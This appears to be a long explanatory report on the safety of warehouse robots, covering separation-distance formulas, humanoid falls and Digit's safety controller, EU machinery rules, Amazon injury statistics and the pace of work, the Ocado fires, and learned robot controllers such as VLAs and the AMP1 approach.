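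*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists four modes in which robot arms can share a space with people under the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The arm can stop whenever a person enters its space, or move only while a person guides it by hand. It can also keep a distance that depends on how fast it and the person are moving, or limit its power and force so that a collision doesn't injure anyone. Limiting force protects people only if the tool is fairly harmless, since a knife can cut at forces that would be safe for a rubber pad.

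The main standard for robot arms is ISO 10218:2025. It has one part for the robot and another for its installation, and it now includes the formerly separate material on working beside people. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many carriers. Neither standard fully covers a machine like Stretch, which is an arm on a mobile base. The standard for arms, for instance, doesn't address the risks of driving around.

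### How far away a robot must stop

For a robot that keeps its distance from people, engineers calculate how far apart the two must be when the robot begins to react. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

*Sp* = *Sh* + *Sr* + *Ss* + *C* + *Zd* + *Zr*

- *Sp* is the protective separation distance.
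- *Sh* is how far the person moves before the robot is at rest.
- *Sr* is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake.
- *Ss* is how far the robot moves while braking.
- *C* is how far part of a body can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- *Zd* is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- *Zr* is the possible error in the robot's own position.

If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it assumes 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. Suppose the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then 0.3 s to stop. In those 0.4 s, the person can walk 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m. The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking. Together they can close a gap of 0.89 m, before any allowance for intrusion or measurement error.

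The allowances can be larger than this total. With a scanner near the floor, *C* can be about a metre, because a person can lean forward and reach over the beam before their leg breaks it.

The person's own walking accounts for 72% of the 0.89 m, so a robot that stops sooner gains mainly by giving the person less time to approach. With the same reaction time and equally hard braking, the distances at other speeds are:

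| Robot's speed | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.49 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.89 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 1.92 m |

Doubling a robot's speed from 1 to 2 m/s more than doubles its stopping distance, so a fast robot in a busy aisle will spend much of its time stopped.

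In a mixed fleet, the robots also set off one another's sensors. Most sensors react to a carrier as they would to a person, so an arm slows down or stops every time a carrier brings it a shelf unit. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose letting machines come closer than people before the arm reacts, since a collision between two robots only costs money. Their thermal cameras could detect a person up to 4 m away, but clothing weakens the signal. Weight isn't a reliable way to distinguish people from machines either, because a heavily loaded worker can put as much weight on one foot as a light vehicle puts on one wheel.

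The proposal would save time, but it would make the protective stop depend on correctly identifying what is in front of the robot. The simple scanner stops the robot for anything, so its errors are mostly unnecessary stops. A system that misclassifies a person as a carrier would let the robot come too close to that person.

### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

When the power is cut, a wheeled cart rolls to a halt or is held by its brakes, but a standing humanoid falls over. If a 70 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 550 joules. That is not much less than the 650 joules of a 1,300 kg machine such as Stretch rolling at 1 m/s. Walking at 1 m/s adds only 35 joules, so limiting the humanoid's speed hardly reduces the danger of a fall.

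According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an early version of Digit, the humanoid that moves totes for GXO, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. A carrier can safely cut its power when it loses the signal, but the same rule made Digit fall whenever it had trouble communicating with the controller.

Agility put a safety controller on board its humanoid robot Digit, which can intervene if the main controller has a bug or makes a bad decision. The safety controller provides safety functions at Performance Level d (PL d), according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility also introduced a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until Digit has come to a gentle stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid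 robot Digit*.

The stop works only if something keeps the robot balanced throughout. If the fault is in the software that moves the legs, the safety controller can either leave that software running for another second or cut the power and let the robot fall. Engineers could add a second, simpler controller that only sits the robot down, but they would have to show that it works from any posture, including halfway through a step while carrying a heavy tote. Even a working balance controller can't keep the robot upright if a knee motor breaks.

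Balancing also increases the separation distance. Suppose a humanoid walking at 1 m/s reacts in 0.1 s but needs another second, and half a metre, to finish its step and stand still. The person can walk 1.76 m in those 1.1 s, and the motion terms add up to 2.36 m, compared with 0.89 m for the first robot. The formula doesn't include the space a robot might fall into, which for a tall one adds well over a metre on every side.

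In Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* (2026), David Brandt works out how reliable fall prevention should be from how badly a fall could injure someone, how often people are nearby and whether they could get out of the way. A robot weighing more than 30 kg can injure people, and nobody can dodge one that falls on them from behind. Brandt concludes that fall prevention needs at least performance level (PL) c where protective footwear and controlled access keep injuries minor, and PL e elsewhere. Digit's PL d controller can reliably command a stop, but that doesn't ensure that the robot will keep its balance.

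Brandt is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells robot arms that compete with humanoids. He also compares a six-jointed arm with a humanoid that has about 200 degrees of freedom. That number is closer to a human body's than to that of today's humanoids, most of which have a few dozen. His reasoning about falls is still sound, and no humanoid maker has published failure rates that answer it.

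### An unfinished standard and a new Digit

Agility proposed a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. According to the original proposal, available from the British trade association MTA, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and no other ISO standard covers their use in industry. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, lists the text as a committee draft under consultation. It has advanced from a working draft since Brandt wrote in February 2026, but it must pass further votes before publication.

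The draft applies to any industrial robot that needs active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It therefore includes a two-wheeled balancing robot but not a humanoid upper body on a stable four-wheeled base. It covers only workplaces that keep the public out, and a second part will cover installing such robots. China is also at the drafting stage, and Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to complete the standards by 2028.

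*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity. It also found that standards lagged behind the technology.

Agility has unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without a barrier. It detects people and stops or sits down if necessary, and it warns them with lights and sounds before it moves (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that FORT Robotics will supply a hand-held stop device and sensors placed around the building, which could detect someone behind a shelf before the robot can. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027.

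Agility calls this "cooperative safety", meaning people and robots can share a space but don't handle the same object at the same time. Melonie Wise, then an Agility executive, told Tech Briefs that there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids. Digit 5 may become the first, but Agility has so far shown only a design. The company reports that every humanoid it has deployed works behind barriers whenever its movement or balance could endanger people.

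Digit's operating record is still too short to fill the gap. Claims Journal reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if no Digit had fallen in that time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that falls happen less than once in about 22,000 hours, which is in the range of PL a. Demonstrating PL d from experience alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure. That would take 500 robots more than a year if each worked 5,000 hours a year, and a major software update might restart the count.

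Engineers normally calculate a performance level from the failure rates of the parts and from how well one part can take over if another fails. This works for scanners and brakes, but a walking controller can also fail because of a software error or a strip of plastic on the floor, and parts catalogues don't list failure rates for those.

### Learned safety functions under EU law

Digit 5 uses AI to detect people, which brings it close to a category that European lawmakers treat with special caution. The EU's new machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to the European Parliament, it requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. Four are familiar hazardous products such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to carry out safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

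This rule depends on what the learned software does rather than on how many jobs the robot can do. A generalist arm with a learned controller would fall into neither category if an ordinary laser scanner provided the protection. A carrier with a single job would fall into at least one if its protective stop relied on a network that kept changing.

It is less clear how the regulation applies to a network that stops learning before the robot is sold. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term might cover only systems that keep learning in use, which would exclude most machine-learning products, or it might include any system that learned during development.

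Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and they must let people correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must make it possible to record the safety decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. A specialised robot meets the first requirement easily, because its maker defined the task before building it. The requirement is harder to meet for a robot sold for tasks that nobody specified in advance, and its maker may have to supply a list of permitted tasks.

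The rules are still changing. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) ended the direct application of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to machinery. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A company designing a humanoid for sale in 2027 will therefore not yet know all the rules.

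### Limits in the body and limits in software

Engineers can often impose the same limit in the robot's body or in its software.

| Limit | In the body | In software |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | A bolted base and mechanical stops on the joints | A boundary the robot may not cross |
| Force | Motors too weak to crush a hand | A cap on motor torque |
| Tools | A paddle that can't hold a knife | A list of objects the robot may pick up |
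| Speed | Gears with a low top speed | A speed limit for each zone |

Mechanical stops reduce the space an arm can reach even if it has a fault, as *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* explains. However, physical limits can't adapt, so a carrier with low gears is slow even at night, when nobody is on the floor.

Software limits can be almost as good if they run in the separate safety controller. A speed limit there counts as containment, because the controller measures the speed independently and stops the robot if it is moving too fast. The same limit in the fleet manager is only a permission. An intruder could remove it from every robot at once, whereas replacing the gears in 100 carriers would take days and somebody would notice.

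Limits on tools are the hardest to move into software. A simple controller can compare reach, force and speed with a maximum, but to enforce a ban on knives, software has to recognise a knife, perhaps one half hidden in a carton. That takes a learned model, which can make mistakes. Changing a generalist's hand is much safer than relying on that software. Digit 5 can be fitted with a paddle, a pincer, a claw or a five-fingered hand, so a company could give it paddles for moving totes and lock the five-fingered hands away.

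### Are specialists easier to certify?

A single specialised robot is usually easier to assess for safety than a single generalist. A manufacturer's risk assessment starts from what the robot is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. For a robot that only carries goods, this list is short, and certifiers know how to test it against established standards. A generalist's list has no obvious end, and the standard for its balance isn't finished.

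A fleet needs more than a certificate for each machine. When machines work together, the EU regulation requires the risk assessment to cover how they interact, and their stop controls must also stop any related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. For example, if Stretch stops while the conveyor beside it keeps going, cartons could pile up at the far end and fall on someone. The American standard for mobile robots, R15.08, also treats a fleet as a system, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The advantage of specialists therefore shrinks as a company connects more kinds of them.

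Supporters of generalists can reply that nobody has to certify a humanoid for every task, because a company can confine it to one job in one place. GXO does this with Digit, which moves totes from mobile robots to conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that pilots elsewhere are similarly limited to repetitive work on mapped routes, with the robots often partly separated from people.

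I think the reply succeeds as far as safety goes.

A fence works however general the robot's controller is, so a fenced humanoid can be as well contained as a fenced arm. A company can also move the humanoid to a different job after a new assessment, without buying another machine.

But the confined robot loses most of its appeal. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If those figures are in feet, the enclosures would fill about 2,800 square metres. The buyer still pays for legs and joints that the job may not need. McKinsey says typical prototypes cost $150,000 to $500,000 and advises makers to match joints, strength and sensors to the first few jobs, which would make the generalist more like a specialist.

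Giving a robot a new job also brings new paperwork. If a company taught Digit to open cartons with a blade, the change could count as a "substantial modification" under the EU regulation if the manufacturer hadn't planned for it and it required new guards tied into the safety system. If Stretch broke down, the company couldn't send the Digit behind the plexiglass to unload the lorry until it had built a second enclosure at the loading bay and assessed the job there.

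## What warehouse injuries and accidents show

Fences, scanners and protective stops keep robots from hitting people, but many warehouse injuries don't involve a collision. According to Amazon, strains and sprains from repeated movements, awkward postures and heavy lifting make up more than half of its recordable injuries. Researchers, journalists and trade unions have argued for years about whether Amazon's specialised robots make such injuries more or less common. Their results conflict partly because they count different things.

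### Fewer severe injuries, or more?

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran's *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025) found that severe injuries were 40% lower and non-severe injuries 77% higher with warehouse robots. The data came from more than 140 American Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

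A severe injury here is one that makes someone miss work, such as a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries are mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which may put a worker on lighter duties. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), published by Greenwood's own university, George Mason, adds that the increase was especially sharp at busy times such as the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale.

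Whether workers are better off overall depends on the original mix of severe and non-severe injuries. If a traditional warehouse has 66 severe injuries and 34 non-severe ones, applying both percentages gives about 40 severe and 60 non-severe, so the total stays at 100. If the original split were 50 and 50, the total would rise to about 119.

Earlier investigations had found higher rates of serious injury at robotic sites. Reveal's *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020) used leaked weekly records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses for 2016 to 2019. Among warehouses of the most common type, which ship small and medium-sized items, the serious injury rate was more than 50% higher at those with robots. *Primed for Pain* (2021), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American trade unions, used the injury reports that Amazon has to file with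 the government. It compared 46 robotic warehouses of this type with 20 that had no robots. In 2019 the robotic ones had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 5.1 at the others.

The table combines the coalition's breakdown of injuries by type with the 2021 figures from the Strategic Organizing Center's *The Injury Machine*. Each pair gives the robotic rate first and the non-robotic rate second, per 100 full-time workers.

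| Year | Time off work | Lighter duties | All recordable injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6.1 / 3.7 | 1.5 / 1.4 | 8.7 / 5.8 |
| 2018 | 6.4 / 4.0 | 1.5 / 1.0 | 8.9 / 5.5 |
| 2019 | 4.6 / 3.7 | 3.3 / 1.5 | 8.9 / 6.2 |
| 2020 | 1.7 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 2.5 | 6.1 / 5.3 |
| 2021 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 4.9 / 3.5 | 7.3 / 5.7 |

The last column also includes injuries that needed medical treatment beyond first aid but no change of work. In its text for 2021, the coalition calls 7.3 and 5.7 the rates of "serious" injuries, but its chart lists them as the total rates for all types of injury.

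### Why the findings differ

Reveal and the unions count an injury as serious if it leads to time off or lighter duties, while Burtch and colleagues count an injury as severe only if it leads to time off. A picker who sprains a wrist and spends two weeks at a desk is therefore a serious case for Reveal and the unions but a non-severe one for Burtch and colleagues. Some injuries of this kind must contribute to both the 77% increase and the unions' higher serious rate.

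This can't be the whole explanation, because time off work, counted on its own, was also more common at the robotic warehouses in 2017, 2018 and 2019. It was lower only in 2020, by about a quarter. The 40% reduction presumably depends on which warehouses the study included and how it adjusted for differences between them. The unions left out warehouses for large items, few of which are listed as robotic in their data. If the study included these among its non-robotic warehouses, their heavy lifting would make the robotic ones look safer.

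Amazon also didn't choose at random which buildings got robots. Reveal found a 2019 safety report in which each robotic site in one north-eastern region expected 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers for Prime Day. The report labelled this influx of new people a high-risk situation. A robotic warehouse with many inexperienced workers might have more injuries than a traditional one even if the robots made no difference, so the unions' unadjusted rates could overstate the harm robots do.

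The most serious complication is that Amazon changed how it dealt with injured workers. Under its "temporary light duty" programme, it gave people who couldn't do their normal jobs other work, such as labelling photographs to train its machine-learning software. In an August 2019 email, Amazon's safety director for robotic warehouses wrote that the programme could cut lost-time injuries and compensation costs by 70%.

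The table fits this very closely. Between 2018 and 2019, the rate of time off at robotic warehouses fell by 1.8, the rate of lighter duties rose by 1.8, and the total stayed at 8.9. At non-robotic warehouses the changes were much smaller. The programme seems to have reached the robotic sites first or had more effect there.

That matters for the 2025 study, whose data cover those years. In the example with 66 severe injuries, a warehouse could produce the same result by moving 26 people from sick leave to lighter duties, without preventing any injuries. This is plausible, since 68% of the injuries Amazon reported in 2017 involved time off. Some of the apparent fall in severe injuries may therefore be a fall in sick leave.

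But relabelling can't explain why non-severe injuries rise at busy times, or why the total was higher at robotic warehouses in all five years of the unions' data. Burtch and colleagues also found evidence that the faster pace of work was at least partly responsible for the non-severe injuries. That conclusion is better supported than the claim that robots prevent 40% of severe injuries.

### Amazon's reply and newer figures

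Amazon says its robots make work safer. In an interview published by Amazon, Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, cites company figures for 2022 in which recordable injuries were 15% less common at robotic sites than at non-robotic ones, and injuries requiring time off work were 18% less common.

The light-duty programme can't explain the 15%, because an injury that puts a worker on lighter duties is still recordable. But Brady doesn't say which sites Amazon compared. If the non-robotic group included warehouses for large items or delivery stations, where the unions found a higher injury rate than in fulfilment centres, Amazon's figure and the unions' could both be correct.

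An Amazon spokesperson also told Retail Brew (*Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure*, 2023) that the unions' injury rates were "based on incomplete data", because they left out large companies that do similar work but report under other industry codes. This is a reasonable objection to comparing Amazon with its competitors, but it does not obviously affect a comparison of two groups of Amazon's own warehouses. The same is true of Amazon's claim that it records injuries more diligently than other companies do.

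Injuries have become less common since then. Amazon reports that its recordable rate in American warehousing fell by 39% over the six years to 2025, and its lost-time rate by 79%. One would expect such a gap if many injured people now go to lighter duties instead of taking time off. An analysis reported in The Nation (2024) found 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 Amazon workers, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry. But in 2025 the recordable rate fell by 16% while the lost-time rate didn't change, and moving people from time off to lighter duties couldn't have caused that.

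The unions remain critical. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) found that in 2024 Amazon's injury rate was still more than 80% above the company's goal for 2025, and its serious injury rate was nearly twice that of other warehouses. Amazon's figures for 2025 don't separate robotic sites from the rest, so we can't tell from them whether the robots caused the improvement.

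The number of recorded injuries also depends on what treatment clinics give. Three medical providers at a Colorado clinic that treated Amazon workers told Reveal that the clinic's directors had instructed them to avoid any treatment that would make an injury recordable. The clinic's owner denied putting pressure on staff. Injury records used to oversee a warehouse are therefore likely to reflect incentives as well as safety.

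### How robots that work properly cause injuries

The likely mechanism is faster, more repetitive work. In a traditional warehouse, a picker walks between shelves to find and scan items. Reveal reported a usual target of about 100 items an hour, or one every 36 seconds, with much of that time spent walking. Once carrier robots bring the shelves to a workstation, the picker no longer walks, and the variety of movement disappears. Managers at robotic sites expected up to 400 items an hour, or one every nine seconds. In posts the researchers studied, workers described targets two to three times as high as those at traditional sites.

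Many workers appreciate that the robots take over a tiring job, and some described the work as "not physically exhausting". But pickers now repeat the same reach, bend and twist for a whole shift, while software measures the time between items and alerts managers to anyone who falls behind. According to Reveal, Amazon's internal reports attributed 74% of 2018 injuries among stowers and pickers at robotic warehouses to ergonomic problems such as repetition and bending.

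*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff, drew on company documents about Project Elderwand, an Amazon study of how much repetition a worker's back can take. The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* reports the study's estimate that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of a lower-back injury increased. If each item takes one such movement, someone picking 100 items an hour makes 1,000 movements in a shift, well below the limit, while someone picking 400 an hour passes it in less than five hours.

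The project team proposed more breaks. An Amazon representative quoted in Transport Topics' *Amazon Rejects Senate Report on Workplace Safety Standards* called the proposed solutions ineffective and said the company had made other ergonomic improvements. In its own response, Amazon called the Senate report's premise "fundamentally flawed".

The best evidence that pace matters comes from 2020. In March, because of the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining people for working slowly but kept the robots in its warehouses. It brought back a revised version of the disciplinary policy in October. Robotic warehouses had 44% more recordable injuries per worker than non-robotic ones in 2019, but only about 14% more in 2020. By 2021 the difference was back up to 28%.

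A second internal study, Project Soteria, directly examined the pause in discipline. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that the study found a lower risk of injury both from the pause and from a temporary policy of giving workers more time off. Company leaders declined to keep the policies, citing a possible effect on productivity. Amazon introduced the two policies in the same period and also hired many people in 2020, so the slower pace may not explain all of the reduction in risk.

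A study at another retailer supports the view that job design matters. Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, surveyed 1,506 workers at 16 warehouses of one American company, which did the same work with robots, conveyors or hand-pulled carts. Workers at fixed stations, where robots brought them the shelves, reported higher physical demands, were less satisfied and were more inclined to quit than those who walked around with a mobile robot. Both kinds of robot are specialised, and the company and its products were the same, so the difference probably comes from how the job is arranged around the machine. However, Kowalski relied on workers' own reports and didn't count injuries.

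Even so, the faster system may result in fewer injuries overall for the same number of parcels. If a warehouse handles twice as many items per worker and its injury rate per worker is 44% higher, injuries per item fall by 28%. The person at the workstation still has a riskier job, and a company that reported only injuries per parcel would conceal that.

### What a fleet manager doesn't track

These strain injuries can happen when every robot is working correctly. The carrier arrives on time, its protective stop works, and the fleet manager records a successful delivery. An engineer who searched the robots' logs for the cause of a picker's back injury would find nothing wrong. The harm comes from the pace of work that the carriers, software and targets set together, and testing a carrier alone doesn't reveal it.

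Oversight of such a fleet therefore has to include the people in it. A supervisor would need to know how many items each person handled, how long their breaks were and how high the shelves they reached into were. The fleet manager could also hold back the next shelf once a worker reached a limit. Using Project Elderwand's figure, that limit would average 194 repetitive movements an hour over a ten-hour shift.

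Such a limit is easy to remove when orders pile up. Amazon tested rotating workers between jobs, which reduced injuries, but half of the trial sites turned off one form of rotation during Prime week in 2019. Another trial blocked off the highest and lowest shelves so that workers wouldn't have to stretch or bend. Five of the six warehouses suspended it before Prime Day. Reveal calculated that Prime Day week had nearly 400 serious injuries, the most of any week that year. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury* found that injury levels still rose by as much as 59% during Amazon's busy periods in 2023.

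A generalist robot wouldn't necessarily help. If a humanoid carried totes to the same workstation at the same rate, the picker would have the same sore back. If it did the picking, the strain would disappear, but a specialised arm could remove it too. For the worker, it matters which movements are left for people and who decides how fast they have to make them.

Sometimes robots should take over more of the work. Cecilia Hoyos, whom Reveal interviewed, had spent a shift lifting heavy boxes from a trailer onto a conveyor, which is the job the robot Stretch was built to do. She went back to it the next day and ended up with a hip injury that kept her off work for months.

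### The fires at Ocado

Machines in a specialised fleet also fail, and two fires at warehouses of the British online grocer Ocado had much simpler causes than a bad plan. Ocado stores groceries in stacked crates under a metal grid, and robots drive across the top to lift them out. In February 2019 a fire destroyed its warehouse in Andover. Ocado traced it to an electrical fault in a battery charger, which set fire to a robot's plastic lid. In July 2021 another fire started at its warehouse in Erith after three robots collided on the grid.

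These robots had about as narrow a job as a robot can have, which limited what their controllers could do, but a lid could still burn. Packing many machines closely together above the stock also helps a fire spread. Like a humanoid with a large battery, these robots need ordinary fire precautions, which here include materials that don't burn easily, heat detectors near the chargers and sprinklers that reach the grid.

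### The missing comparison with generalists

All the Amazon studies compare warehouses that have specialised robots with warehouses that have fewer or none, so they can't establish whether generalist robots would have injured more people or fewer. Humanoids have been in use too briefly for a similar study, however carefully their makers record incidents.

Digit's 65,000 hours of operation equal about 32 years of full-time work. If one person had worked beside a Digit for all that time, we would expect two or three injuries at the 2021 rate for Amazon's robotic warehouses. A 40% reduction would prevent about one of them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A record with no injuries would also be partly due to Digit's barriers.

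GXO's plan for up to 1,000 Apollos could provide a much better test. If all 1,000 robots each ran for 5,000 hours a year with one person nearby, the same injury rate would produce about 180 injuries annually, enough to detect a 40% difference. GXO would have to introduce the humanoids at similar warehouses in a random order and compare them with sites that used specialised machines for the same jobs. It should also classify injuries by the physical harm to the worker, because Amazon's records show how much a severity rate can change when an employer gives injured people other work.

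## How one learned model controls a robot across many tasks

Most evidence about generalist robots will come from laboratories until humanoids have a longer record at work. Researchers usually test the controller on an ordinary robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The best-known general controller is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. In 2026, general-purpose AI models that control the arm by writing code became a serious alternative.

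### From camera images to movements

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence. When someone tells the robot to peel vegetables, it repeats these steps:

1. The robot sends the network images from up to four cameras, including some from the past few seconds, and the positions of its joints.
2. A second network turns the instruction into a smaller step, such as "pick up the peeler". A person can also supply this step.
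3. The largest part of the VLA, with about 4 billion parameters, processes the images and text.
4. A smaller part starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into the next 50 movements.
5. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these movements, and the network then calculates a new set from newer images.

Most of the robots make 50 movements a second, so they act on each set for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The training also allows for a computing delay of up to 0.24 seconds. In the worst case, a movement therefore depends on images about three-quarters of a second old. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 metres in that time. This delay is another reason to leave the protective stop to a separate scanner.

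A supervisor can read the smaller steps as they appear. An image generator can give the VLA a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a supervisor could check too. But nobody can read the calculation that turns the text and pictures into 50 movements.

### Training on many robots and tasks

Training usually has two or three stages, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026). The network first learns from text and images on the web, then from recordings of people operating robots remotely. Some developers add a third stage to improve the finished controller.

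Physical Intelligence trained its model on recordings from many kinds of robot in laboratories and homes, videos of people doing chores, and failed attempts by earlier models. A network that imitated all of this equally would learn the mistakes too, so the developers labelled the recordings with speed, quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot works, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Versions of the model trained without these labels, or without the earlier models' attempts, did considerably worse.

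In the company's tests, the same network made espresso and folded boxes and laundry about as well as separate networks trained through practice at each job. It also folded a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although it had no laundry training on those arms, and it did as well as expert remote operators on their first attempt. A buyer could therefore change the robot's job, or even its body, without retraining the network from scratch.

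### What fine-tuning adds and removes

A company that only wants jars packed can train a VLA further on that job. *ExpReS-VLA* (2025) reports that this usually requires 1 to 100 hours of recordings and that learning new skills can erase old ones.

Training on movements can also damage what a network learned from the web. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) tested a vision-language model before and after training on robot recordings alone. Its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to detect the objects. Adding an equal amount of ordinary picture questions to the training data didn't prevent the damage.

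*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, with the model it was built from. OpenVLA's recognition had declined most for traffic signs, arrows, public-information symbols and weather symbols, but it could still recognise colours. This matters for safety because a robot with these gaps could sort cartons by colour and still ignore a "no entry" sign.

One way developers can limit such losses is to stop the movement part's training from changing the part that processes images and text, which continues to learn from ordinary pictures. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reports that this method speeds up training and helps in unfamiliar situations. π0.7 uses a version of it.

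Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *FIERCE*, training small networks that each do one job. A small network first copies successful demonstrations, which can come from a generalist. It then practises on the real robot while a larger network scores its progress and its risk of failure. These scores can conflict. For example, pushing a crooked plug towards a socket looks like progress but may jam it, while pulling back to straighten it looks like a setback. After 300 practice attempts, the developers keep only the small network.

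| Controller | Putting a peg in a hole | Stacking cups |
|---|---|---|
| General VLA (π0.5) | 40% | 50% |
| The same VLA, fine-tuned for the task | 78% | 82% |
| Small network, demonstrations only | 30% | 38% |
| Small network after practice | 91% | 93% |

The small network also responded within about 22 milliseconds in 95% of cases, compared with 94 milliseconds for the VLA. Tan and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the 12-point average lead over the fine-tuned VLA may be luck. They also claim no safety guarantee. Judging by the table, though, practice seems to matter more than narrowness, because the single-task network did worse than the generalist before practising.

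### A general AI model at the controls

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks with household objects. The tasks test whether a controller can recognise colours, sizes and categories, stack or turn objects, and follow instructions that involve counting or position. The controllers had learned only from recordings of real robots, so they couldn't have memorised the simulator. The best controller, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts. An attempt could count as a success despite a mistake, as when a robot completed its task but also put an orange in the bin without being asked to.

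*On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a 2026 Apple study by Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, tried a different approach called AMP1. A general-purpose AI model receives camera images and writes a short program that measures the objects and sets out a timed path for the gripper. The surrounding software rejects paths that are too fast or out of reach. After each movement, the model can check new images and write the next program. The model had no demonstrations of the tasks or training on them.

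The table compares AMP1 with VLAs and with a world-action model, a similar network that also predicts what the cameras will show next.

| Controller | RoboLab-120 | With vaguer instructions | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 85.6% | 84.0% | not tested |
| AMP1 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.8% | 79.8% | 104 of 108 |
| Leading VLA | 49.2% | not given | not tested |
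| Leading world-action model (FLUX 3 Action) | 42.9% | 28.4% | 49 of 108 |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 15.2% | 30 of 108 |

AMP1 made ten attempts at each RoboLab task. The researchers attribute 121 of Gemini's 173 failures to the benchmark, for example because an object was too wide for the gripper. Performance depended mainly on the AI model. With the same surrounding software, the weakest of 13 models succeeded 12.8% of the time. An operator who switched to a cheaper model would therefore have to test the robot again.

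The real trials covered twelve tasks, each repeated nine times. When told to put every tool except the hammer in a bin, AMP1 succeeded all nine times, while the other two controllers succeeded three times and two times and sometimes picked up the hammer. AMP1 failed in four of the 108 trials, when cubes spilled or a bowl rolled off the table, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

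AMP1 is far too slow for most warehouse work. A successful task took 280 seconds on average, and the arm spent 211 of those seconds waiting. The model also can't change a movement once it has begun, so if a jar slips, it may hit the floor before the next program is ready.

AMP1 also had an advantage in the real trials because it was allowed to continue after a collision, while the other controllers' trials ended. The software leaves collision checks to the model, and the arm sometimes hit the table or a bin. Its built-in collision reflex then stopped it, and AMP1 could clear the error. Without this permission, AMP1 succeeded in 94 of 108 trials, still well ahead of the other controllers. In a workplace, a person should have to clear such a stop, because the arm might have hit a hand.

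### Which specialists did it beat?

Bagherieh and colleagues call VLAs and world-action models "specialists" because developers train them on robot demonstrations, though many other researchers call the same networks generalists. The study shows that a model with broad training can control a robot arm more reliably than networks trained for robotics. It doesn't compare that model with a machine like Stretch, or with a small network trained for one job.

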